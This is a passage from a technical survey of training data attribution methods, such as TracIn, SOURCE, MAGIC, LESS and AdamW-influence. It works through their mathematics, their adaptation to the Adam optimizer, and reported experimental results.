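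Schioppa and colleagues also tested how long the effect of a small change to the data stays predictable. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify sentence sentiment, and trained a ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-10. They fixed the batch order and all random choices, so that two runs could differ only because of the change.

The first experiment resumed training from a checkpoint in the middle of training, with extra weight on 16 training examples. The distance between the altered and original model weights grew exponentially with the sum of the learning rates, quickly at first and then more slowly. For BERT, the slower phase had growth rates between 30 and 130. At a rate of 30, the distance doubles each time the sum of the learning rates increases by 0.023. With a constant learning rate, TracIn's first sum alone would let the distance grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

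The toy run does the opposite, because its later steps shrink every difference. The factor $1 - \eta h$, where $h$ is the curvature in some direction, is below 1 where the loss curves upwards and the step is short, and above 1 where the loss curves downwards. The most negative curvature that Schioppa and colleagues report for their ResNet is about −5. At a learning rate of 0.01, a difference along such a direction would grow by 5% a step, and by a factor of about 130 in 100 steps if the direction stayed the same.

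The second experiment used 32 training examples and 16 test examples. The researchers reduced the weight of one training example at a time by 0.01, continued training, and compared the changes in test loss with influence scores computed once, at the starting checkpoint. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and declined steadily. In this test, "TracIn" means a single gradient dot product used to predict the effect of further training, so the result does not show how well a sum over checkpoints describes past training.

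Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores predict only the effects of a limited number of further training steps, and that retraining from scratch is the wrong way to judge them. They also used the scores to correct misclassified test examples. For each one, they took up to 50 extra training steps on either its top 50 proponents, relabelled with the correct answer, or its top 50 opponents. On the sentiment task, both methods did much better than relabelling random training examples that carried the wrongly predicted label. On CIFAR-10, the proponents raised the success rate by only 2%, and the opponents did not help because only 54% of them had the test example's correct label.

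### Hydra and SOURCE

Hydra, published in 2021, is one of several methods that reduce the computation the unrolled formula needs. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that Hydra sets the Hessian to zero, so the product becomes the identity. This avoids computing with the Hessian, but Hydra still has to store many intermediate results from training. Its score for $z$ is the sum of $\frac{\eta_s}{b}\,\nabla\ell(w_T, z') \cdot \nabla\ell(w_s, z)$ over the steps that used $z$. This is TracIn with the test gradient taken at the end of the run, which removes one of TracIn's two differences from the unrolled formula. In the toy run, Hydra gives A 0.5 and B 0.75. Its score for A is 0.125 above the true 0.375, while the unrolled estimate is 0.125 below it. Setting the Hessian to zero is harmless if later steps barely change the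 effects of earlier ones, but Bae and colleagues found that an accurate Hessian is important for good results on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

Their own method, SOURCE, replaces the step-by-step product with averages. They split the run into a few segments and assume that the gradients and Hessians keep the same average throughout a segment and vary independently from step to step. They also average over random batches, so an example is in the batch with probability $b/n$ at each step. Consider a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, average Hessian $H$ and average gradient $\hat g$ on example $z$. A visit that has $j$ more steps after it in the segment contributes $\frac{\eta}{n}(I - \eta H)^j \hat g$ to the change in the weights. The sum over the segment is a geometric series:

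$$\frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} (I - \eta H)^j\, \hat g \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\big(I - (I - \eta H)^K\big) H^{-1} \hat g \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\big(I - e^{-\eta K H}\big) H^{-1} \hat g$$

In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the gradient therefore gets the weight

$$\frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}$$

When the curvature is low, this approaches $\eta K / n$, the sum of the learning rates over the segment divided by the number of training examples. That is the weight $\omega_i$ of the checkpoint sum. When the curvature is high, it approaches $1/(n\sigma)$, the weight that influence functions give. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the three weights compare as follows, each times $1/n$:

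| Curvature $\sigma$ | TracInCP | SOURCE | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 9.95 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.32 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the steepest direction, TracInCP's weight is a hundred times SOURCE's, because TracInCP ignores how quickly later steps on other examples undo one example's effect on the parameters. In the flattest direction, influence functions weight the gradient a hundred times too heavily, because they assume that training has converged. SOURCE's weight stays close to $1/(\sigma + \lambda)$ with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$. People who use influence functions often add such a constant to the Hessian to make it invertible, and usually have to tune it by hand.

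SOURCE matches TracInCP only in the weights, since it still takes the test gradient at the end of the run. If all directions were flat, SOURCE would be a checkpoint version of Hydra.

Each later segment multiplies the effect of an early segment by $e^{-\eta K H}$. This makes SOURCE suitable for models trained in stages. If a model learned from one dataset and then from another, the multiplier for the second stage shows how much of the first dataset's effect remains. Bae and colleagues estimate the averages from six checkpoints in three segments, which takes six times as long as influence functions because the computation time is proportional to the number of checkpoints. They found that SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than TracIn in most of their tests.

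They also approximate the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature if the loss is convex in the model's outputs. This keeps the calculation stable, but later segments can then only shrink an early example's effect. SOURCE therefore cannot represent growing differences between runs like those Schioppa and colleagues found.

### Data value embeddings

Wang and colleagues keep the individual steps but don't need to know the test example in advance. Everything in the unrolled formula except the final test gradient depends only on the training run. They compute that part for each training example and call it a data value embedding. For a new test example, a training example's score is the dot product of its embedding and the final test gradient.

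To avoid Hessians they approximate the curvature of a batch by multiplying each example's gradient with itself, as an outer product, and adding up the results. Write $v_s(z)$ for the embedding of example $z$ at step $s$. Wang and colleagues add up the gradients in a batch instead of averaging them, so there is no factor $1/b$:

$$v_s(z) = \eta_s \nabla\ell(w_s, z) - \eta_s \sum_{t > s}\, \sum_{x \in B_t} \big(\nabla\ell(w_t, x) \cdot \nabla\ell(w_s, z)\big)\, v_t(x)$$

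The first term alone would give Hydra's score. The second subtracts an amount for each later example $x$ whose gradient points in a similar direction. For example, Wang and colleagues note that an early text on quantum computing matters less to the final model if the run later includes many more texts on the subject. Because of this subtraction, leave-one-out gives little credit to duplicates.

The curvature approximation is meant mainly for the cross-entropy loss of classifiers and language models, and it fails badly on the toy run. At a weight of 1, B's gradient is −3, so the approximate curvature is 9, while the true curvature is 1.

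The program works backwards from the last step and needs only gradients recorded during training, compressed to 1,024 numbers each. For Pythia, a language model with 410 million weights, it processed 667.5 examples per second once the gradients were on disk. An efficient implementation of influence functions processed 41.6 per second, because it has to recompute every training gradient on the final model. On a small MNIST network trained with SGD for three epochs, the program's embeddings ranked examples much as real removals did, both when Wang and colleagues dropped an example from only the last epoch and when they dropped it from all three. Influence function scores correlated very weakly with the effects of the same removals.

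Wang and colleagues then used the embeddings to examine when in training an example matters. In a Pythia run on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection, average influence was very high for a brief period at the start, low for a long stretch, and gradually higher towards the end. They attribute the opening peak to the large gradients of the first steps. Later examples make smaller changes, and further training overwrites more of those changes the longer it continues.

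These curves come from the embeddings, but a separate experiment supports them. Wang and colleagues trained the model while picking, at each step, examples whose gradients matched those of a validation batch. Picking examples this way only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked about as well as doing it throughout, with less than a fifth of the added compute. The result is also evidence against leaving the early checkpoints out of a TracInCP sum, at least for someone interested in the final model.

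Self-influence also behaves differently here. TracIn makes every example its own proponent, but Wang and colleagues found an exception with GPT-2 trained for three epochs on encyclopedia text. They scored training examples for a test passage on a military video game that also appeared in the training set. After the first epoch, a passage on war history ranked above the test passage's own copy, which had appeared in the low stretch of the run and whose effect later training had reduced. The copy ranked first after the second and third epochs.

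### MAGIC and the smoothness of training

Both SOURCE and the embeddings approximate the Hessian. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiates exactly through the whole training run, including the internal state of optimizers such as Adam. For plain SGD the result is the same as Hara's formula, so the toy scores would again be 0.25 and 0.75. The exact derivative is with respect to an example's weight in training, so the effect of removing the example completely is still an extrapolation.

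The backward pass needs the training state at every step, in reverse order. The program stores a few of these states and recomputes the rest. For a run of $T$ steps, this takes about $T + T\log T$ training steps and memory for about $\log T$ states. In practice, processing one test example takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

Two runs on the same data usually give different models, so no method can fully predict the outcome of a fresh run from the data alone. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the starting weights, the batch order and all other random choices, and ask how a particular model would have turned out with different data.

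MAGIC tests its predictions with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the Spearman correlation between the test losses of models retrained without random subsets of the training data and the losses that the summed scores predict. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. It reached 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, where earlier methods did no better than chance. The LDS falls as the removed share grows towards 20%, because the prediction extrapolates further from the original data.

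These results show that Schioppa and colleagues went too far in ruling out retraining from scratch as a test, but they depend on the training recipe. Ilyas and Engstrom require training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. A straight-line prediction can work if a 2% change in weight has about twice the effect of a 1% change. Many standard recipes are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take effort. A simple workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. However, the data from those steps then gets no scores, and the opening phase mattered most in Wang and colleagues' Pythia run.

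### What the 2026 studies add

MAGIC needs a separate backward run for each test example, which is impractical for hundreds of them. Because differentiation is linear, a backward run that starts from a weighted mix of many test gradients returns the same mix of their influence scores. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) use this to reconstruct approximate scores for every test example from a limited number of mixes, with one additional forward pass through the differentiated run for each mix.

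MAGE and SPELL are two ways to choose the mixes. MAGE minimizes the total error in the scores, and SPELL aims for a high LDS averaged over all test examples. These goals conflict because a few test examples with very large scores dominate the total error. For 500 CIFAR-10 images and 100 backward runs, MAGE had a relative error of 0.16, but its LDS with 1% of the data removed was only 0.34. SPELL had an error of 0.78 and an LDS of 0.45. SPELL's LDS was 0.34 with 50 backward runs, and MAGIC's was 0.91 with all 500. On a language model with 92 million weights, SPELL's LDS was 0.39 with 50 runs and 0.55 with 100, against 0.995 for MAGIC. Someone who cares about 50 particular predictions would do better to use the 50 runs on those.

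Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, studied when MAGIC's scores are valid. They trained language models with 86 and 152 million weights from scratch, on half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The 86-million-weight run had 30,518 steps, and the backward derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, or by a factor of more than $10^{52}$ over the whole run. The largest number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about $3 \times 10^{38}$, so 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Clipping the derivative during the backward pass made all the scores finite but not correct. The LDS was 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, which is indistinguishable from chance with 12 retrained models per run.

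The scores predicted the effects of removing data well over some short stretches of training. Starting from saved checkpoints of the larger model, Lee and colleagues scored only the next 100 steps and retrained from the same checkpoints without random subsets of the data. The LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 in four such windows, and was lowest while the model was beginning to learn the arithmetic. The smaller model also had windows between 0.90 and 0.99 with 512 text blocks per step. The LDS fell to −0.08 when the window was lengthened to 400 steps and to 0.08 when the batch was reduced to 64 blocks. Window length and batch size changed together in these tests, so it is unclear which of them lowered the LDS.

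Stronger damping in the optimizer, which limits the size of its updates, stopped the model from learning the arithmetic at all. The model did learn it when Lee and colleagues clipped the gradients during training or switched to the Muon optimizer, but they still had to use short windows of training instead of the full run.

A comparison on the same retrained models tested MAGIC against Grad-Dot, the gradient dot product at a single checkpoint. Grad-Dot's linear datamodeling score (LDS) was close to zero, which is evidence against it as a way to predict the effect of removing examples, even over a short window. The comparison did not include a sum over several checkpoints.

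Even valid scores applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new rankings of the same text blocks correlated with the original ones at between −0.01 and 0.09. A data owner who asks whether a text is valuable in general would get a different answer from each run. But the share of each type of data among the highest and lowest scores was stable across runs.

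Blocks of worked examples were one of four types of arithmetic data. When Lee and colleagues deleted all of them and continued training for eight epochs from the point where the skill was just appearing, the model solved none of 200 test problems, against 148 after they deleted an equal amount of random data. Adding up the scores would have suggested that the worked examples as a group hardly mattered, because their average score was near zero, even though they made up more than twice their expected share of both the most helpful and the most harmful 5%.

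## Adam and other optimizers

Every TracIn formula so far assumes that a training step moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient. That holds for plain SGD, but people train most language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which compute a different step from the same gradient.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. If $G_t$ is the average gradient of the batch at step $t$, they are

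$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\,G_t + \beta_1\, m_{t-1}$$

$$v_t = (1-\beta_2)\,G_t^2 + \beta_2\, v_{t-1}$$

The first moment $m_t$ averages recent gradients, and the second moment $v_t$ averages their squares, entry by entry. Common settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. Both averages start at zero, so Adam corrects for the slow start by dividing them by $1-\beta_1^{t+1}$ and $1-\beta_2^{t+1}$, which gives $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. The AdamW step is then

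$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon} - \eta_t \lambda\, w_t$$

The root second moment $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ is the typical size of a weight's recent gradients. Dividing by it gives weights with large and small gradients steps of similar size, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The last term, weight decay, pulls every weight towards zero at a rate set by $\lambda$. Plain Adam leaves out this term.

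### The score for one step

The Taylor expansion of the test loss is the same for any optimizer, and only the update that goes into it changes. Let $D_t$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $1/(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon)$ and let $c_t = (1-\beta_1)/(1-\beta_1^{t+1})$. With the AdamW step, the estimated drop in test loss has three parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\eta_t c_t}{b}\sum_{z\in B_t} g'_t\cdot D_t\nabla\ell(w_t,z)}_{\text{this batch}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\eta_t\beta_1}{1-\beta_1^{t+1}}\; g'_t\cdot D_t\, m_{t-1}}_{\text{earlier batches}} \;+\; \underbrace{\eta_t\lambda\; g'_t\cdot w_t}_{\text{weight decay}}$$

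The part for this batch looks like TracIn's minibatch rule, except that a rescaled gradient replaces the raw training gradient.

Adam's rescaling can reverse TracIn's ranking of training examples. Suppose the test gradient is (1, 0.1) and two training examples have the gradients P = (0.1, 0) and Q = (0, 5). The raw dot products are 0.1 for P and 0.5 for Q, so TracIn ranks Q first. If the root second moments are (0.1, 10), Adam rescales P to (1, 0) and Q to (0, 0.5). The scores become 1 and 0.05, so P ranks first. Q's raw gradient is larger than P's, but it is only half the usual size for the second weight, which tends to have large gradients.

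Rescaling can also change the sign of a score. A training example with the gradient (0.1, −5) has a raw score of −0.4 but a rescaled score of 0.95, so TracIn would list it as an opponent even though a step on it lowers the test loss.

### Momentum spreads an example over later steps

With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, a step late in training applies only 10% of the current batch's gradient. The next step applies another 9%, and the one after that 8.1%. Ten steps apply 65% of the gradient, and 22 steps apply 90%.

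TracIn-Ideal credits each step to the example used at that step, which is wrong under momentum because the step also includes earlier examples' gradients. In the toy run without rescaling, with $\beta_1 = 0.5$ and no bias correction, the step on A = 2 moves the weight from 0 to 0.5, and the step on B = 4 moves it to 1.625. A's gradient accounts for 0.25 of the second move's 1.125, or 22%, but TracIn-Ideal gives B the whole 2.18 drop in test loss at that step. When the run ends, a quarter of A's total contribution is still in the momentum and never reaches the weight.

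Momentum spreads each training gradient over many steps, so a careful first-order score would multiply each portion by the test gradient at the step that applies it. A sum over checkpoints can usually skip this. The portions add up to the whole gradient, since $(1-\beta_1)(1+\beta_1+\beta_1^2+\dots) = 1$. If the gradients and the scaling change little over a few dozen steps, the total is nearly the same as if one step had applied the whole gradient.

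### The second moment makes shares fail to add up

An example's gradient also affects the second moment, which is in the denominator of the step. For example, on the first step of training a single weight, a batch might contain two examples with gradients 1 and 3. After bias correction, $\hat m_0$ is the batch gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v_0}$ is its absolute value, so the weight moves by $\eta$. It would also move by $\eta$ if the batch contained only one of the two examples. The two separate steps therefore sum to $2\eta$, while the joint step is $\eta$.

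Someone could fix the denominator at its value for the whole batch, which is 2. The shares are then $0.25\eta$ and $0.75\eta$ and add up correctly, but removing either example would not have shortened the step at all. Deng and colleagues handle this by differentiating the whole update. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, dropping $z$ from the batch changes each coordinate of the next weights by about

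$$\frac{\eta_t}{b}\cdot\frac{\nabla\ell(w_t,z)}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}}\left(\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_1^{t+1}} - \frac{1-\beta_2}{1-\beta_2^{t+1}}\cdot\frac{\hat m_t\, G_t}{\hat v_t}\right)$$

The subtracted term is the example's effect through the denominator. On the first step the two terms cancel, as in the example above. Later, with the common settings, the first fraction is 0.1 and the second is 0.001, so the subtracted term is small unless the batch gradient is unusually large. A batch gradient 30 times the usual size raises the root second moment by 38%, which shortens that step by about 27%. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the second fraction is 0.05 and the subtracted term can be as large as half of the main term.

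### Weight decay belongs to no example

Weight decay changes the test loss at every step, but no training example causes that change. Suppose P and Q form a batch of two and the learning rate is $\eta$. Ignoring momentum, P lowers the test loss by $0.5\eta$ and Q by $0.025\eta$. If the weights are (2, −1) and the weight-decay coefficient $\lambda$ is 0.01, weight decay lowers it by $0.01 \times (2 - 0.1)\,\eta = 0.019\eta$, almost as much as Q does. Scores under AdamW therefore cannot add up to the total drop in test loss without a separate term for weight decay.

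Weight decay also shrinks the effect of earlier examples by a factor of $1-\eta_t\lambda$ per step. This is usually negligible: at a learning rate of 0.0001 and a $\lambda$ of 0.01, it removes about 1% of the effect over 10,000 steps.

Together these points give a checkpoint sum for Adam. With $\omega_i$ as before, the sum of the learning rates since the last checkpoint divided by $n$, it is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \omega_i\; g'_{t_i}\cdot D_{t_i}\, g_{t_i}$$

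Comparing the total with the real drop requires adding, for each interval, $\lambda\, g'_{t_i}\cdot w_{t_i}$ times the sum of that interval's learning rates. The formula ignores each example's own effect on the denominator and assumes that momentum averages out. It also requires the second moments at each checkpoint, which published checkpoints often omit. For a model with 7 billion weights, the second moments take 28 gigabytes at four bytes each, twice as much as the weights take at two bytes each.

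### LESS

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted the checkpoint sum to Adam to choose data for instruction tuning, which trains a language model on requests paired with good answers. From about 270,000 such pairs, they wanted to find the ones that would help with a particular kind of task, given only a few examples of it. Training with SGD would have suited the original formula but produced a weaker model. After tuning on a random quarter of the pairs, Llama-2-7B averaged 44.0 on three benchmarks with SGD and 46.9 with Adam.

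Their method, LESS, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pairs for four epochs, saving a checkpoint after each. This warm-up run also supplies Adam's moments.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of every candidate pair and put it through Adam's formula with the saved moments. The result, $\Gamma_i(z)$, is the direction in which Adam would move if the next step used only that candidate. Compress it to 8,192 numbers.
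3. Average the gradients of the target examples in each subtask, without Adam's rescaling, and compress them in the same way.
4. Score each candidate against each subtask, keep its highest score, and train on the top 5%.

The score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i\, \cos\!\big(g'_i,\, \Gamma_i(z)\big)$$

Here $g'_i$ is the averaged target gradient at checkpoint $i$, and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in that epoch. Instruction tuning usually lowers the learning rate during training, so weighting each candidate by the rate at its own step could give it a higher score just because it came up earlier in the epoch.

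Ideally, the scores would use the checkpoints and optimizer moments of the final training run, but that run depends on which data the scores select. The warm-up avoids this circular dependency.

The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. Xia and colleagues use it because an example's gradient is an average over the tokens of its answer, and averaging over more tokens gives a shorter vector, so plain dot products favour short answers. For the reasoning benchmark BBH, dot products selected answers averaging 19 tokens, compared with 101 for the cosine and 105 for random choice. Unlike the dot product, the cosine doesn't estimate a drop in loss, and its scores can't be added up.

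Xia and colleagues then varied the method. These are average scores for Llama-2-7B over the same three benchmarks, after training on the selected 5%:

| Method of selection | Data used in warm-up | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | 46.0 |
| Gradients of the untuned model, without Adam's rescaling | none | 46.2 |
| Dot product instead of cosine | 5% | 45.7 |
| One checkpoint instead of four | 5% | 47.8 |
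| LESS as described | 5% | 49.3 |
| Sign of each gradient entry | 100% | 47.8 |
| Raw gradient | 100% | 49.7 |
| Adam direction | 100% | 50.5 |

The Adam correction, which motivated the method, improved on raw gradients by only 0.8 points. On the question-answering benchmark TydiQA, raw gradients scored slightly higher, 58.1 against 57.9. Replacing the dot product with cosine similarity added 3.6 points. Leaving out the warm-up lost nearly all of the gain, but that test also removed the Adam rescaling, because the pretraining moments it needs were not available for the untuned model. Keeping only the sign of each gradient entry, which imitates Adam in its first steps, did worse than using the raw gradient.

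The best-known result is that training on 5% of the data, chosen by LESS, can beat training on all of it, as it did in five of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was for Mistral-7B on BBH, with 56.0 against 53.0 for the full data. Llama-2-7B did better with the full data on two of its three benchmarks. On GSM8K (school mathematics problems), training on the full data gave 30.5 and training on the LESS selection gave 21.0, which Xia and colleagues attribute to the many relevant examples in the full collection. On MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), two models scored higher untuned than after training on the LESS selection. Llama-2-13B scored 55.3 untuned and 54.0 tuned, and Mistral-7B scored 62.4 untuned and 61.8 tuned.

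The examples LESS selected often had the same type of task as the target rather than similar wording. For a Bengali question about a passage, a word-matching method and a method that compared the model's internal representations both picked Bengali texts from unrelated tasks, while LESS picked an English question about a passage. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one GPU, after which selecting data for a new task took less than a minute.

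### A later test of LESS

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz et al., 2026) separates two choices that LESS combines: how to represent the examples and how to pick from the resulting list. It compares LESS's gradient features with the base model's hidden states and with the output of an ordinary sentence encoder.

In one experiment they ranked the candidates by similarity to the target examples, split the ranking into ten bands, and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each band. With the gradient features, the loss on the target examples rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest. With the other two kinds of features, the correlation between similarity and loss was weak, and in some cases the farthest band gave the lowest loss. The experiment directly tests the derivation, which implies that training on examples whose gradients align with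 the target gradient should lower the target loss.

Lower loss did not reliably produce better answers. In the nearest band, the examples picked by the sentence encoder led to better test performance than those picked by LESS on four of five tasks, even though the loss on the target examples was much higher. Xia and colleagues had already warned that a lower validation loss does not always mean higher accuracy in instruction tuning.

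Nayak and colleagues varied the number of selected examples from 500 to 10,000 and found that gradient features gave the best test performance on three of five tasks, though random subsets often matched them as the number grew. With a different pool of candidates, features that take less compute matched or beat the gradient features.

LESS's selection rule, which keeps the candidates with the highest similarity to any one target example, gave the highest loss on three of the five tasks. For small selections, going through the target examples in turn and taking the nearest remaining candidate for each worked better. This is likely because under LESS's rule a few target examples with many close neighbours can use up the whole budget. Sorting TracIn scores to choose training data could lead to the same problem, with or without Adam's rescaling.

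### In-Run Data Shapley for Adam

LESS scores data using a separate warm-up run, whereas the Adam version of In-Run Data Shapley, by Ding and colleagues, scores examples during the real run, as the SGD version does. It holds the optimizer's moments fixed at their current values and estimates how each example changes the next step. To make the score linear in the example's gradient, it expands Adam's denominator around the previous step's second moment and drops the higher-order terms. The resulting score is the rescaled dot product plus a term from the accumulated momentum.

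The momentum term is the same for every example in a batch, so it does not affect their ranking within the batch. Including it in a Shapley value is harder to justify, because momentum moves the weights whether or not an example is in the batch, and so it should cancel when one subtracts the payoff without the example from the payoff with it. Keeping the term can distort comparisons between examples from different batches, because momentum is more helpful at some steps than at others.

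Rescaling also affects the shortcut for computing dot products. The test gradient for a layer is the outer product of two short vectors, but it usually stops being one after Adam divides each entry by a different number. A program can still avoid building every training gradient by rescaling the test gradient once, as a matrix $M$, and computing $e^\top M a$ from each training example's error signal $e$ and input $a$. In the earlier example, the test gradient had the rows (2, 1) and (−2, −1). If the root second moments are (1, 0.5) and (2, 1), $M$ has the rows (2, 2) and (−1, −1). With $e = (3, 1)$ and $a = (1, 2)$, the result is 3 × 6 + 1 × (−3) = 15, the same as multiplying $M$ and the full training gradient entry by entry and summing.

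Ding and colleagues compared their scores with the changes in test loss from actual one-step Adam updates. The Pearson correlation was above 0.99 for the Adam scores and 0.84 for the SGD scores. Across learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$, the correlation for the Adam scores stayed above 0.96. These figures are for the formula without the linear shortcut. The correlation between the shortcut's scores and the formula's was generally 0.98, but 0.75 in the first ten steps, when one gradient can change the moments a lot.

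This is the closest test of what TracIn is meant to estimate, the drop in test loss from a single step. A correlation of 0.84 means that raw gradients still provide much of the relevant information in an Adam run.

The difference was much larger in a search for the source of a text. Ding and colleagues trained a small language model, rewrote training passages, and ranked about 1,000 passages by their contribution to the rewritten versions. After a light paraphrase, the original's average rank was 6.6 with the Adam scores and 150 with the SGD scores. For a new text on a similar topic, the ranks were 69.4 and 233. An ordinary word-matching search gave the original an average rank of 1.4 for paraphrases and 328.4 for new texts on similar topics. The SGD scores' poor results are hard to reconcile with the SGD version's original test, where such sources ranked near the top of a far larger collection.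 Using the wrong optimizer's formula may matter more in some training runs than in others.

Ding and colleagues also removed data from a set of 5,000 film-review sentences and retrained a classifier. Accuracy was 88.8% after removing the lowest-scoring 10% and 87.0% after removing a random 10%. With 20% removed, accuracy was 87.2% and 86.8%, a difference of three sentences in a validation set of 872. A parallel experiment used SGD for both the scores and the training, so it does not show how well SGD scores work for choosing which data to remove from an Adam run, which is how someone using plain TracIn would apply them.

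Ding and colleagues also estimated Shapley values by retraining on random subsets, once with SGD and once with Adam. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. They conclude that an example's value depends on the optimizer. But retraining estimates are noisy, and Ding and colleagues don't report how well two estimates with the same optimizer agree, so noise may explain part of the low correlation.

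### Capturing the optimizer's state

Rescaling makes it harder to store gradients for later use. Random projection mixes many gradient entries into each stored number, while Adam divides each entry by its own root second moment. If a program stored only the sum of each gradient's two entries in the earlier example, it would keep 0.1 for P and 5 for Q, and could no longer divide the first entry by 0.1 and the second by 10. The program has to rescale before compressing, so it needs the second moments when it captures the gradients. Traceprop's compressed gradients mix entries this way, so they can't be used to compute Adam scores after the run.

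Liu and colleagues built this order into dattri-LLM. The user passes the training optimizer to the library. During each backward pass, the library recovers each example's gradient entries from the stored inputs and error signals, applies the optimizer's update rule to them, and keeps only the result. To save space, it can keep a random subset of the entries instead of a projection, because each kept entry still belongs to a known weight. The user can switch the rescaling off for the test gradient, which should stay raw.

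For methods that unroll the run, the library also records the moments before and after every update. The batch gradient that the optimizer used then follows from the definition of the first moment:

$$G_t = \frac{m_t - \beta_1 m_{t-1}}{1-\beta_1}$$

The same code works for every optimizer in PyTorch's standard collection that treats each weight separately. With Muon, the score should still use the update the training gradient produces, but the diagonal matrix $D_t$ can't express that update because Muon transforms a layer's whole update matrix at once.

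### AdamW-influence and its error taxonomy

Deng and colleagues sorted the errors of methods that follow a training run into three groups to measure how a wrong optimizer formula affects predictions of the effect of removing training data. *Config-level* errors come from a formula that doesn't match the training procedure, including its optimizer, batches, data order and learning-rate schedule. Replaying the training log fixes all of these except the optimizer. *Algorithm-level* errors come from approximations such as the first-order expansion. *System-level* errors come from rounding and from GPUs that don't give exactly the same result twice. These also affect retraining, and the team found them small.

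Their correction for the optimizer, AdamW-influence, is an unrolled estimate of the effect of dropping an example from one step. The SGD version follows the resulting change in the weights through the rest of the run. Under AdamW, the change also sits in the two moments, so the method follows three lists together:

1. Remove the example from the batch gradient at its step, and work out how the two moments and the next weights change.
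2. At each later step, multiply the change in the weights by the Hessian of that batch to get the change in the batch gradient.
3. Feed this into the two moments, and use them and the weight decay to get the change in the next weights.
4. At the end, take the dot product of the change in the weights with the final test gradient.

The program carries this out backwards for all training examples at once, using the same outer-product approximation of the Hessian as data value embeddings. It takes about three times the working memory and computation of the SGD version because it tracks three lists instead of one. For larger models, it runs on ten random subsets of the weights and averages the results.

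Deng and colleagues compared both methods with trajectory-specific leave-one-out, which drops an example from one training step and repeats the rest of the run. The table gives the Spearman correlations for models trained with AdamW.

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
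| Convolutional network (CNN), MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

AdamW-influence was better in every row. The largest relative improvement was 500%, for the CNN at $10^{-3}$, but both correlations there are too low to be useful. The gains for GPT-2 matter more in practice because they turn a moderate correlation into a strong one.

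The reverse check supports the explanation. When Deng and colleagues trained the fully connected network with SGD at $10^{-3}$, SGD-influence reached 0.707 and AdamW-influence reached 0.047. Each formula works for its own optimizer, so the AdamW version is not better in general.

All of these runs were short. The MNIST runs had 78 steps, the GPT-2 runs in the table had 48, and the Llama run had 64. The MNIST runs also used a $\beta_2$ of 0.95, which gives each example more effect on the denominator than the usual 0.999 does.

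Liu and colleagues, several of whom were also on Deng's team, repeated the test on 16-step runs. On GPT-2, AdamW-influence without random subsets reached a correlation of 0.845, compared with 0.833 for MAGIC, which differentiates exactly through the run, so approximating the Hessian evidently did no harm over so few steps. For 64 test passages, AdamW-influence took 1,137 seconds without subsets and 28 seconds with subsets of 8,192 entries per layer, which lowered the correlation to 0.762. With subsets of that size, the correlation was 0.639 for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 0.633 for one with 7 billion.

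### How the error grows, and what a short horizon buys

Matching the optimizer does not remove the error from the first-order approximation. On the fully connected MNIST network, Deng and colleagues found that nearly all the remaining error came from predicting the change to the final weights, and very little from converting that change into a change in loss.

This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in the run. Each step adds an error that scales with the learning rate, and later steps propagate it. For GPT-2 with blocks of 256 tokens, doubling the number of blocks from 512 to 1,024 doubled the number of steps. The correlation of AdamW-influence then fell from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at $10^{-5}$. For examples used in the last few steps of the MNIST runs, AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost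 perfectly at all three learning rates.

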